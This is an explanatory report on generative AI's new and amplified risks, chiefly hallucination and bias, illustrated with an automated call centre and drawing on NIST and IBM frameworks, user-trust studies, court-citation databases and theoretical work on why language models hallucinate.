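# Hallucination and Amplified Bias: The New and Magnified Risks of Generative AI

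## Predictive AI, generative AI, and the split between new and amplified risks

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, speech, images or other content in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar example. Generative AI is a kind of machine learning, the practice of fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. For most of that field's commercial history, programs did the narrower work of sorting, scoring and forecasting, and banks, insurers and telephone companies had years to learn how they go wrong. Generative systems share many of the old faults, sometimes in a worse form, and add a few that the older programs hardly had. The best known of the old faults is bias, and the best known of the new ones is hallucination, the production of convincing falsehoods.

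A company that automates its customer phone line may well encounter both, because it can use an older type of program and a generative one on the same call.

### From sorting calls to answering them

A predictive model returns a label, score or number from a fixed set of possible outputs. To build a program that sorts incoming calls by topic, for example, developers collect several thousand past calls, each of which staff have labelled as one of five topics: billing, technical fault, cancellation, change of address or other. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the staff's. When a new caller says "you charged me twice in March", the program gives each label a score, perhaps 0.86 for billing and small amounts for the rest, and the telephone system puts the call in the billing queue. The program may choose the wrong label, but it can only choose from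 these five.

If the program is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, about 86 of every 100 calls with a score of 0.86 will concern billing. The company can then pick a threshold, say 0.6, and send every call that scores lower to a receptionist.

A generative model has no such short list of outputs. The kind that matters most in a call centre is the language model, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words). The text that goes in is the prompt. It contains the customer's question and usually also a hidden "system prompt", in which the company sets the tone, the task and the limits. From the prompt the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole reply of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

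P(reply | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each step resembles the call sorter's choice from a fixed list. But the list has tens of thousands of entries or more, and a reply can take hundreds of steps, so the number of possible replies has no practical limit. The choice also usually involves some randomness. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, a 2026 Massachusetts Institute of Technology briefing by van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, points out that the same input can produce a different output each time.

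The probabilities come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. It picks up grammar and many facts, along with much that is outdated or was never true. In post-training, developers train the model further, for example on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions, stays polite and refuses some requests. Abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know, depends heavily on post-training.

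Neither round of training reliably gives the model a particular company's current refund terms. Suppose the model has written "Your refund will arrive within". Companies commonly write "five days", "ten days" and "fourteen days", so all three are likely continuations, whatever this company's policy is. The usual remedy is retrieval, which adds documents to the prompt so that the model answers from them.

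### The stages of an automated call centre

In a typical design, a call passes through six stages. Speech recognition turns the caller's voice into text. Retrieval searches the company's policies and the customer's records for passages close in meaning to that text and adds them to the prompt. The language model then writes a reply or selects a next step. If that step is an action on the account, such as a refund or a change of address, the model sends a command to another program. One executive told van der Meulen and colleagues "we're on the hook" when talking about acting on the model's recommendation without checking it first. A synthetic voice reads the reply aloud. If the system fails or the caller insists, there should be a hand-off to a person. An early error can carry through to later stages. If speech recognition transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the customer can get the wrong answer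 even when every later stage works perfectly. Some groups of callers encounter such errors more often than others.

Supervisors already treat such uses as ordinary. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, lists customer service among banks' "normal-course" uses in its framework for examiners, alongside credit decisions and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). The framework calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Dickey reported in *AI by any other name?* that a White House order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". Government offices use the technology too. In a March 2026 presentation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology listed customer support chatbots among its own uses of AI (NIST, 2026). Neither document measures adoption. The OCC's description would fit both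 a bank with one automated enquiry line and a bank that automates every call, although a fault could reach far more customers at the second.

### Hallucination and the quarrel over its name

A hallucination is fluent, plausible output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. It can contradict the prompt, as when a caller says she wants to cancel her broadband and keep her telephone line, and the model's summary reads "customer wishes to cancel both services". Anyone with the transcript can catch this error. A hallucination can also contradict the world, as when a caller asks for the nearest branch and the model gives a street address and opening hours in a town where the company has no branch. Someone has to look up the branch to catch this error, because nothing in the conversation reveals it.

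Published definitions of hallucination differ in their details, which affects how many hallucinations are counted. IBM's *Hallucination risk for AI* defines them as inaccurate or untruthful content "with respect to the model's training data or input". On a strict reading, a model that faithfully repeats an outdated price from its training data has not hallucinated, even though the price is wrong. The generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, uses truth as the standard instead. It covers "erroneous or false content" that a system presents with confidence, as well as output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts something the system generated earlier in the exchange. The OECD's *Risks and Unknowns* has the loosest wording, "incorrect yet convincing outputs". NIST's definition is the most useful for a call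 centre, because it doesn't matter to a customer whether a false answer came from the training data.

NIST also attributes hallucination to the way generative models work. They approximate the statistical distribution of their training data, and a statistically likely sentence can be false. The way developers train and score the models is another cause.

NIST calls this "confabulation" and treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial. A footnote records some commenters' objection that both words attribute human characteristics to software, which NIST counts as a separate risk because people may then trust the software in the wrong way. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has objected to "hallucination" for a different reason, that it makes plain errors sound like charming quirks. Both objections have some merit. Hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language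 model producing a wrong address perceives nothing. But doctors also use "confabulation" for a less familiar human condition, in which patients fill gaps in their memory with invented stories and believe them. "Hallucination" remains the common word, and *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) lists NIST's "confabulation" as a related risk under its own entry for hallucination.

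### Three forms of bias

A system is biased when it systematically treats a group of people worse than others or differently from them. The word "bias" has at least three meanings, and much of the argument over whether generative AI makes bias worse comes from people using different ones.

The oldest form of bias is unequal decisions, such as a model refusing credit or a refund to one group more often than to another in the same circumstances. IBM's *Decision bias* describes this as one group gaining an unfair advantage through the model's decisions, and attributes it to biases in the data that training may amplify.

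Unequal quality of service, in which a system works worse for some people, is less visible because nobody has made a decision. IBM uses the 2018 Gender Shades study to illustrate decision bias, but the study is really an example of unequal service. It tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women, the group they misclassified most. Such a gap between groups, in error rates or outcomes, is called a disparity. For language models, NIST gives the example of weaker performance in languages other than English and in certain dialects. It warns that if a company assumes equal performance, the badly served group can end up worse off than with no system at all.

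The comparison with "no system at all" matters because whether a disparity counts as harm can depend on the baseline. An automated phone line might serve every caller better than the old queue did, but serve some much better than others. NIST acknowledges that views differ on whether this is harm, and limits its examples to cases in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI. This cautious choice excludes cases where everyone gains but the gap widens, which a regulator or court could still treat as harm.

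Stereotyped content is the form of bias that most depends on generation. According to NIST, image generators underrepresented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. In some cases a generator kept producing the stereotype even when the prompt asked for something else. IBM's *Output bias risk for AI* cites the Lensa app, which turned users' selfies into avatars that some users found sexualised and racialised. A language model that talks freely with customers can easily make stereotyped assumptions about a caller's job, family or competence, while a call sorter with five labels has little room to do so.

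### Two schemes for what is new

IBM has the more explicit scheme. Its *AI risk atlas*, a public catalogue last updated in February 2025, tags each risk as "traditional", "amplified" or "specific". Traditional risks apply to both older and generative models. Amplified risks are enlarged by generative AI, though they may also exist in older models. Specific risks are new ones that belong to generative AI in particular. An earlier IBM white paper drew much the same lines, describing emerging risks "intrinsic" to the generative capabilities of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. According to Bagehorn and colleagues, the old catalogue was inadequate because the tools IBM's researchers had built to measure fairness, privacy and uncertainty in predictive models did not at first account for the risks specific to generative ones. The quantity of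 training data, the complexity of the models and their randomness helped reveal new risks.

NIST's July 2024 profile, NIST AI 600-1, lists 12 risks "novel to or exacerbated by" generative AI, including data privacy, intellectual property, and easier access to information about weapons. The list does not distinguish the novel risks from the exacerbated ones.

| Fault | IBM's tag | Heading in NIST's profile |
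|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Specific | Confabulation |
| Biased training data | Amplified | Harmful bias or homogenization |
| Unequal decisions | Traditional | Harmful bias or homogenization |
| Stereotyped or unfair content | Specific ("new to generative AI") | Harmful bias or homogenization; also dangerous, violent or hateful content |

IBM's entries on bias fall under all three tags, so the common summary, that hallucination is new and bias is amplified, gives only half of IBM's position. The NIST profile allows a similar reading without stating it. It presents confabulation as a natural result of how generative models work, whereas its passage on bias describes AI systems in general, including generative ones, as increasing the speed and scale at which harmful biases appear and people act on them. It pairs bias with "homogenization", or overly uniform output, and notes that many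 organisations using one model can suffer correlated errors, which occur together because the same or similar models made the decisions.

Hallucination is new to a company that has only run call sorters and fraud scores, but it isn't new to computing. Researchers described it in machine translation in the 2000s, long before today's chatbots, and a translation program is a generative model in the plain sense that it writes text. The tags are also expert judgements that can change between versions. One version of the catalogue, IBM's *AI risk atlas*, marks prompt leaking, in which a user coaxes out a model's hidden instructions, as amplified, while the February 2025 version marks it as specific. The "amplified" tag means that a risk has probably grown, but it doesn't specify whether by a tenth or tenfold.

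The split is useful in practice because an amplified risk usually comes with tests, laws and experienced staff, while a company may have none of these for a new risk. For an amplified risk, the question is whether they can cope with more of it. Van der Meulen and colleagues, who interviewed 62 data and technology executives at 41 organisations in the first half of 2025, instead classify risks by who controls them. "Embedded" risks arrive with the technology, so they lie largely with the provider, the company that makes the model. "Enacted" risks come from the choices of the deployer, the company that uses the model with its own customers. The deployer decides what the system prompt contains, which actions the model may take and when a person must check. A tendency to hallucinate is an embedded risk, while letting a hallucination trigger a refund is an enacted one. A call-centre manager will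 often find this distinction more useful than IBM's tags.

The NIST list may change. In mid-2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page stated that the framework, which the generative profile supplements, was being revised. No revised profile had appeared by early December 2026. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to slides from NIST. A revision on those lines could also affect the 2024 profile, which discusses misinformation by name and partly as a consequence of confabulation. The effect on the entry on harmful bias is harder to predict. For now, the July 2024 text stands. It is voluntary guidance and predates the leading models of late 2026.

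## How a hallucination differs from a classic machine-learning error

A company that has used a program to sort calls for a few years usually has a routine for handling the program's mistakes. Staff count them, compare them with the program's confidence scores, and adjust a threshold when one kind of mistake gets too expensive. Much of that routine has no direct equivalent when a language model answers the caller.

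| | A call sorter's wrong label | A chatbot's hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | Five labels | Any text |
| Right answer to score against | One label per call, which staff can supply | Many acceptable replies, and often nobody has written one down |
| How errors are counted | One call, at most one error | By reply, sentence or claim, with different totals |
| Confidence | A score with every label | No ready-made score for truth |
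| Who can notice | The employee who picks up the call | Someone who knows the fact or looks it up |
| Correction | Transfer the call | Find the people who heard the false answer and put them right |

### Errors that fit in a small table

Suppose the company wants to know how well its sorter spots callers who want to cancel, because those calls go to a specialist team. Staff listen to 1,000 recorded calls and find that 200 are about cancellation. The telephone system sends a call to the team if its score for cancellation reaches a threshold. A confusion matrix sets the program's decisions against the staff's. Here it is for two thresholds, with invented numbers:

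| | Threshold 0.5: to the team | Threshold 0.5: elsewhere | Threshold 0.8: to the team | Threshold 0.8: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller wants to cancel (200) | 170 | 30 | 140 | 60 |
| Caller wants something else (800) | 40 | 760 | 12 | 788 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the sorter finds 170 of the 200 cancellations, for a recall of 85%. Of the 210 calls it sends to the team, 170 belong there, for a precision of 81%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lifts precision to 92% but cuts recall to 70%. Overall accuracy barely changes, from 93.0% to 92.8%, so the choice depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed cancellation costs £20 in repeat calls and complaints, and a misdirected call costs £5, the errors cost £800 at the lower threshold and £1,260 at the higher one. A manager can work this out in an afternoon and choose 0.5 without changing the model.

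The calculation is only possible because four cells cover everything that can happen.

### An invented refund rule

Now a customer asks the same company's chatbot whether she can return a router she bought 20 days ago. The policy allows returns within 14 days. The chatbot replies that routers have a 30-day return period and that, because she has been a customer for over two years, the company will waive the £15 restocking fee. The company has no 30-day period, no loyalty waiver and no restocking fee. (This example is invented too.)

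The loyalty waiver does not fit any cell in a confusion matrix. The company could not have listed it as a possible mistake, because nobody there had thought of such a rule before the reply appeared. Staff can still mark a sample of replies right or wrong, but they have to decide whether this reply contains one error or three, and whether a vague reply that does not answer the question counts as right.

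They also have to ask each question more than once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots day after day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent. Some chatbots also gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Such an answer is correct for only some customers, so a single score can't describe it.

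The confidence score is harder to replace. The software can compute the probability of a whole reply, but that only measures how likely the model was to produce that exact wording. "Routers have a 30-day return period" and "You can return a router for 30 days" make the same claim and split the probability between them. A long reply also gets a lower probability than a short one because it has more tokens. A false sentence in a common phrasing can therefore get a higher probability than a true sentence in a rare one.

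Researchers can build a substitute when answers are short. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o answer trivia questions, then asked it whether each answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". A randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time. That is useful, but the median answer was two words long. The router reply makes three claims, which someone would have to split up before scoring them.

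Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tried to restore the threshold as well. The system generates three answers to the same question and measures how far they agree (A). It rephrases the question and measures how much the new answer overlaps with the old one (P). Then it computes the share of the answer's content words that appear in the documents supplied (C). These give a "support deficit":

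S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

If S exceeds 0.55, the system abstains. On 50 test questions, this rule cut GPT-4o's rate of hallucination, meaning answers where it should have abstained, from 30% to 18% without blocking any answerable questions. But when two supplied documents contradicted each other, the model still answered 7 of 10 questions as if there were no conflict. It relied on one document and ignored the other, so its answers looked consistent and well supported. Even the lowest values that Hintsanen gives for such cases yield S = 1 − (0.67 + 0.46 + 0.26) / 3 ≈ 0.54, just below the threshold. A call centre could easily have this problem if its files contain both last year's refund terms and this year's. A plain instruction to abstain did better in the same test, though it led the model to refuse one of the ten answerable questions. The percentages are rough because the test used only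 ten questions of each type and models that are now old, but the failure on conflicting documents follows from how the score works.

Hallucinations are also harder to correct. One transfer fixes a misrouted call, and the company can add the recording, correctly labelled, to the sorter's training data. The router customer may already have acted on the false rule and posted the parcel. Other customers may have heard the same rule in different words, and a search of the transcripts for "30-day" won't find the one who was told "a month". Adding the true policy to the prompt makes the right answer more likely next time, but it doesn't delete the false one from the model.

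### How well people spot a wrong answer

These errors matter more because customers can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. A caller whose billing question is misrouted to the technical team finds out within seconds. The router customer gets a specific, friendly answer to the question she asked, so she has little reason to suspect it is wrong.

Fluency hides errors partly because readers have learned to take it as a sign of knowledge. This used to be reasonable, since a person who can explain refund terms clearly has usually read them. But a language model writes just as fluently whether or not it has the relevant fact. Many people still look for clumsiness. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the users who had come across hallucinations named poor content quality as the main way to identify them. That method catches only the badly written hallucinations.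 *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and announced by UC Irvine (2025). Across two experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. When the model explained itself in its usual style, people rated a right answer above a wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scores ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about reliability that didn't reach readers.

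Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident when an answer began "I am not sure". On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

These questions were hard for people without specialist knowledge, and the researchers chose them to span all levels of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. A current model would make fewer errors on them, but newer experiments give little reason to think people would be any better at spotting the errors that remained.

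Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a single chatbot exchange about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. After viewing the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, people gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers 3.63.

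Many of the screenshots also signaled high or low confidence with a label, a percentage or a phrase. A high-confidence signal raised the accuracy rating by about 0.15 compared with a low one, roughly as much as being right did. When the researchers revealed which answers were correct, trust in the chatbots that had been wrong fell by about 1.4 points on a five-point scale in the groups with a confidence signal. Participants cared about accuracy, but most hadn't been able to tell which answers were correct. However, they were rating screenshots and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

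In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether regular users learn which systems to believe. Psychology students each had five short conversations with a GPT-4.5 assistant about science and logic questions. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so its false answers were assigned, not hallucinated. The students still had to tell a convincing false explanation from a true one, as a customer does.

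In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer with some students and always for the right answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student on a question the student felt unsure about. Experience with the assistant helped only the students who had seen the correct answer after each conversation. They gave way 61% of the time to the assistant that had always been wrong and 95% of the time to the one that had always been right. Students who had never learned the correct answers gave way 89% and 90% of the time, respectively.

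A further experiment with 420 students isolated the effect of conversation. This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. After a conversation, 42% of students still changed their answers, compared with 17% after a one-line message stating the same wrong answer.

Some evidence points the other way. In the first conversation of the two earlier experiments, about a question the student felt sure of, the assistant won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. People who know something about a subject can tell when an argument is flawed. A caller asking about refund terms seldom has this protection, because she is calling to learn them. She may discover an error weeks later, when her refund is refused.

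She could look up the policy herself, but many people don't check. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that 900 people in the United States, over a month of web browsing, clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to Google's AI-written search summaries. Some of them may have checked in another way, or had a question too trivial to check. Distrusting chatbots in general wouldn't solve the problem. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot was wrong but better when it was right.

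### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers should be among the most likely to catch hallucinations before passing them on, because they have far more reason to check than callers do. Other people can look up the documents they cite, the opposing side looks for weaknesses, and a judge can fine them.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions about AI hallucinations. One of the earliest entries is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers relied on at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, they handed in copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Lawyers have continued to cite invented cases despite more than three years of publicity. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes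 a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in Britain had cited a case that doesn't exist, apparently after an internet search returned an AI-written answer.

Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases at the latest count, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, published on 23 November. It held 1,455 in mid-May. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes some exceptions for decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

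The number therefore shows that invented material has got past its author and into court more than two thousand times, in dozens of countries. It doesn't give a rate per filing, because the database doesn't count filings without hallucinations. The number also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a judge saw no need to mention. American cases are easier to find, so they are overrepresented. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, so the number isn't a count of careless lawyers.

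The trend is also uncertain. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and reported in May that the number was growing year over year. But Charlotin's quarterly count for 2026 fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He credits better models and tools for most of the fall. That is plausible, but the counts for the most recent quarters may still rise, because a decision can take time to reach the database. Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, he doesn't think there are that many cases.

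A much larger study gives his view some support. *A Typology of Typos* (Sobel, Liu and Park, 2026) examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations after chatbots arrived. Roughly 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before chatbots. This is consistent with the database, because ordinary human errors are common enough that a few thousand cases of invented citations can go unnoticed in the total. If a year's filings contained a million citations, 6% would mean 60,000 defective ones, and another thousand invented citations would raise the rate only to 6.1%.

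*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It found a sharp rise in references to works that don't exist, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Scientists are trained professionals too, yet these errors appeared in their papers, and reviewers and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them.

References are also among the easiest hallucinations to catch, because a database can confirm whether a document exists. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes an automated checker that caught every non-existent citation in its test. It did less well with real cases that a brief misquoted (83%) or misrepresented (84%). Checking the router reply is closer to this second task. There is no database of refund rules to search, so a checker has to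 read the whole policy to confirm that the loyalty waiver isn't there.

### How much of the contrast survives

The contrast is weaker when the older system also writes text. Besides the translation programs that hallucinated before chatbots existed, summarisation programs have added facts that the article didn't contain, and speech recognition has produced words that nobody spoke. Engineers could still count these systems' errors, because each output has a source to compare it with. For speech recognition the usual measure is the word error rate:

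Word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

If a caller says "I want to cancel my broadband" and the transcript reads "I want to cancel my broadband today please", two insertions over six spoken words give a word error rate of 33%. The measure is crude because it treats "today" and "please" alike, although only "today" could cut off the customer's service early. Whether there is a right answer to score against depends more on the task than on whether the model is generative. A language model's summary of a call can be checked against the transcript, just as the older systems' output could. An answer about opening hours has no source to check it against unless retrieval supplies one.

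Errors in predictive models can also be harder to detect than the confusion matrix suggests. If a recently widowed caller wants her husband's name taken off the account, the sorter may give "cancellation" a score of 0.9 even though her request fits none of its specific labels. Scores can be badly calibrated, and some wrong decisions are never discovered. For example, a bank that turns down a loan applicant doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid.

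Some researchers go further and treat hallucination as a classification error. Hintsanen argues that the system in effect misclassifies its own unsupported text as supported, and theorists at OpenAI and Georgia Tech have linked hallucination mathematically to ordinary misclassification. In a related argument about law, Sobel and colleagues conclude that a hallucinated citation does not differ in form from any other defective citation, so courts shouldn't treat it differently because of its origin.

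These arguments are sound, but they only address what kind of error a hallucination is and don't give a manager anything to adjust. The call sorter's classification leaves a label and a score in a log, whereas a chatbot's "classification" of its own text as supported leaves no record unless someone builds a system to produce one. The missing score is therefore still a practical difference, though a smaller one for short factual answers. Open-ended output distinguishes chatbots from call sorters, but not from translation programs.

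For a call centre, the most important difference is probably who notices the error. When the sorter makes a mistake, the customer usually reaches an employee who can see that something has gone wrong. With the invented refund rule, the customer can end the call satisfied, leaving a supervisor no reason to open the transcript.

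## Why language models hallucinate

When a chatbot invents a loyalty waiver, it has no reliable information about the company's return policy but answers anyway. This gap in its knowledge comes from pretraining. Post-training should get the model to abstain instead of guessing, but it only partly succeeds.

The most developed explanation of both comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, theorists at OpenAI and Georgia Tech who linked hallucination to ordinary misclassification. Their September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, sets out the theory (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). A revised version, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment on four commercial models (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

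### Writing an answer and judging one

A language model can write falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing two tasks. The first is to write a response. The second, a job for a predictive model, is to label a finished response as valid or invalid. Half of the responses in the second task are valid ones from the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from all plausible but wrong responses.

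A language model can do the second task without extra training by comparing the probability it already assigns to a response with a threshold. It labels the response "valid" if the probability is higher than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%.

For example, the training text might give Mia's birthday many times and never give Colin's. The model then puts nearly all its probability for Mia on the right date. Only that date is above the threshold, so the classifier makes no mistakes about her. For Colin, the model spreads its probability evenly, and each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold. The classifier therefore labels every date an error, including the right one. Colin's true birthday makes up half of the test cases about him, so the classifier is wrong half the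 time.

If someone asks the model to write Colin's birthday instead, it picks a date at random and is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate at writing is almost exactly twice its error rate at judging. The theorem extends this to any pretrained model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses to a question and δ is a calibration term. Suppose 30% of the birthday questions are about people like Colin and the rest are about people like Mia. The misclassification rate is then half of 30%, or 0.15. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". With a calibration term of 0.01, the bound is:

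error rate ≥ 2 × 0.15 − 2/364 − 0.01 ≈ 0.28

The proof treats the two kinds of classifier mistake separately. A wrong response above the threshold counts for at most 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. A right response below the threshold leads to errors less directly. If 30% of the training text consists of responses that the model rates below the threshold, about 30% of a calibrated model's output must also fall below it. Valid responses can make up only part of that output, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so the rest must be errors.

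The theorem needs a weaker kind of calibration than a manager would want from a call sorter, one that concerns only the responses above the threshold. δ is the gap between how often the model produces one of these responses and how often one appears in the training text. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

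A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. If the training text nearly always gives an answer, the calibration term δ is close to 1 and the bound falls below zero, so the theorem permits such a model, but it predicts text very badly. Adding honest abstentions to the training text doesn't change the result much, since the theorem already counts them as valid responses.

### Facts that appear only once

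The worked example assumed that 30% of the questions were about people like Colin. To estimate the real share, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing. The proportion of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species she hasn't recorded.

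In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A pretrained model has to guess at those, so it should hallucinate on at least 20% of new birthday questions. The model may well reproduce the birthdays that appear once correctly. Their share is used only to estimate the share of questions about birthdays that don't appear at all.

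The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%, for facts that follow no pattern:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples that are the only mention of their fact, and *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the third term is about 0.12, which lowers the 20% bound to about 8% even if calibration is perfect. With 100 million, the term is about 0.015 and the bound is about 18%. "At least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that the answers to unseen questions have no influence on training. They can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training, and no training method can anticipate that draw. The same supplement constructs a calibrated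 model whose error rate stays close to *s*, so nobody can prove a much higher lower bound.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gave an earlier version of this result. Its example was a sentence about a woman eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard might usefully predict such a sentence word by word, but almost any sentence of this kind that a model makes up will be false. If half of the posts about people's lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The 2024 analysis did not include prompts or abstentions, so it left open whether a model that can say "I don't know" would escape the bound. The newer theorem settles that question. Kalai and colleagues say that experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely corroborate the predicted relationship.

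The singleton result does not cover the best-documented hallucinations, the invented citations that keep appearing in court filings and scientific papers. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's title usually appears in many places, and Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. They suggested that models may lack the capacity to store every title. The *Nature* paper similarly observes that a neural network is less reliable than a database filled from the same training data. Both suggestions are reasonable, but neither is quantified.

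A company's refund terms fit the theorem better because they may appear on only one web page, and last month's change may be missing from the training data.

### Poor fit, odd questions and bad data

Some errors persist no matter how often the facts appear in the training text, because the model is a poor fit for the task. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He" in place of "She". Its prediction depends only on "out of", so it is the same both times, although the first sentence needs "her mind" and the second needs "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, even with unlimited training text.

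Current models can use much more of the preceding text, but they have some similar limitations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, went through the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. It succeeded by using a better method, and more factual knowledge would not have helped. Answering a phone line involves comparable tasks, such as reading back a long reference number or working out whether 20 days have passed.

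Unfamiliar prompts also cause errors. Some models answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, perhaps because the question closely resembles more common ones with different answers. For the same reason, a caller with an unusual request could get the answer to a similar, more common one.

The training data also contain many falsehoods, which a pretrained model may repeat. The theorems assume perfect data, so real data should make the error rates higher. Finally, some questions, such as what a properly encrypted message means, are too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time, so the only sensible response is "I don't know."

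### Scoring rules that reward a guess

Post-training reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues credit it with curbing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions that models pick up from their data, but they claim that the way developers score models works against it.

Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 60% likely to be right therefore earns 0.6 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing pays even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365. The picture changes if errors cost points. With confidence *c* and a penalty of *L* points, the expected score for answering is:

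*c* − *L*(1 − *c*)

The *Nature* paper uses penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, with these results:

| Points lost for an error | Confidence above which answering pays | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Abstaining earns 0 in every row, so a model that is 60% sure should answer in the first two rows and abstain in the others.

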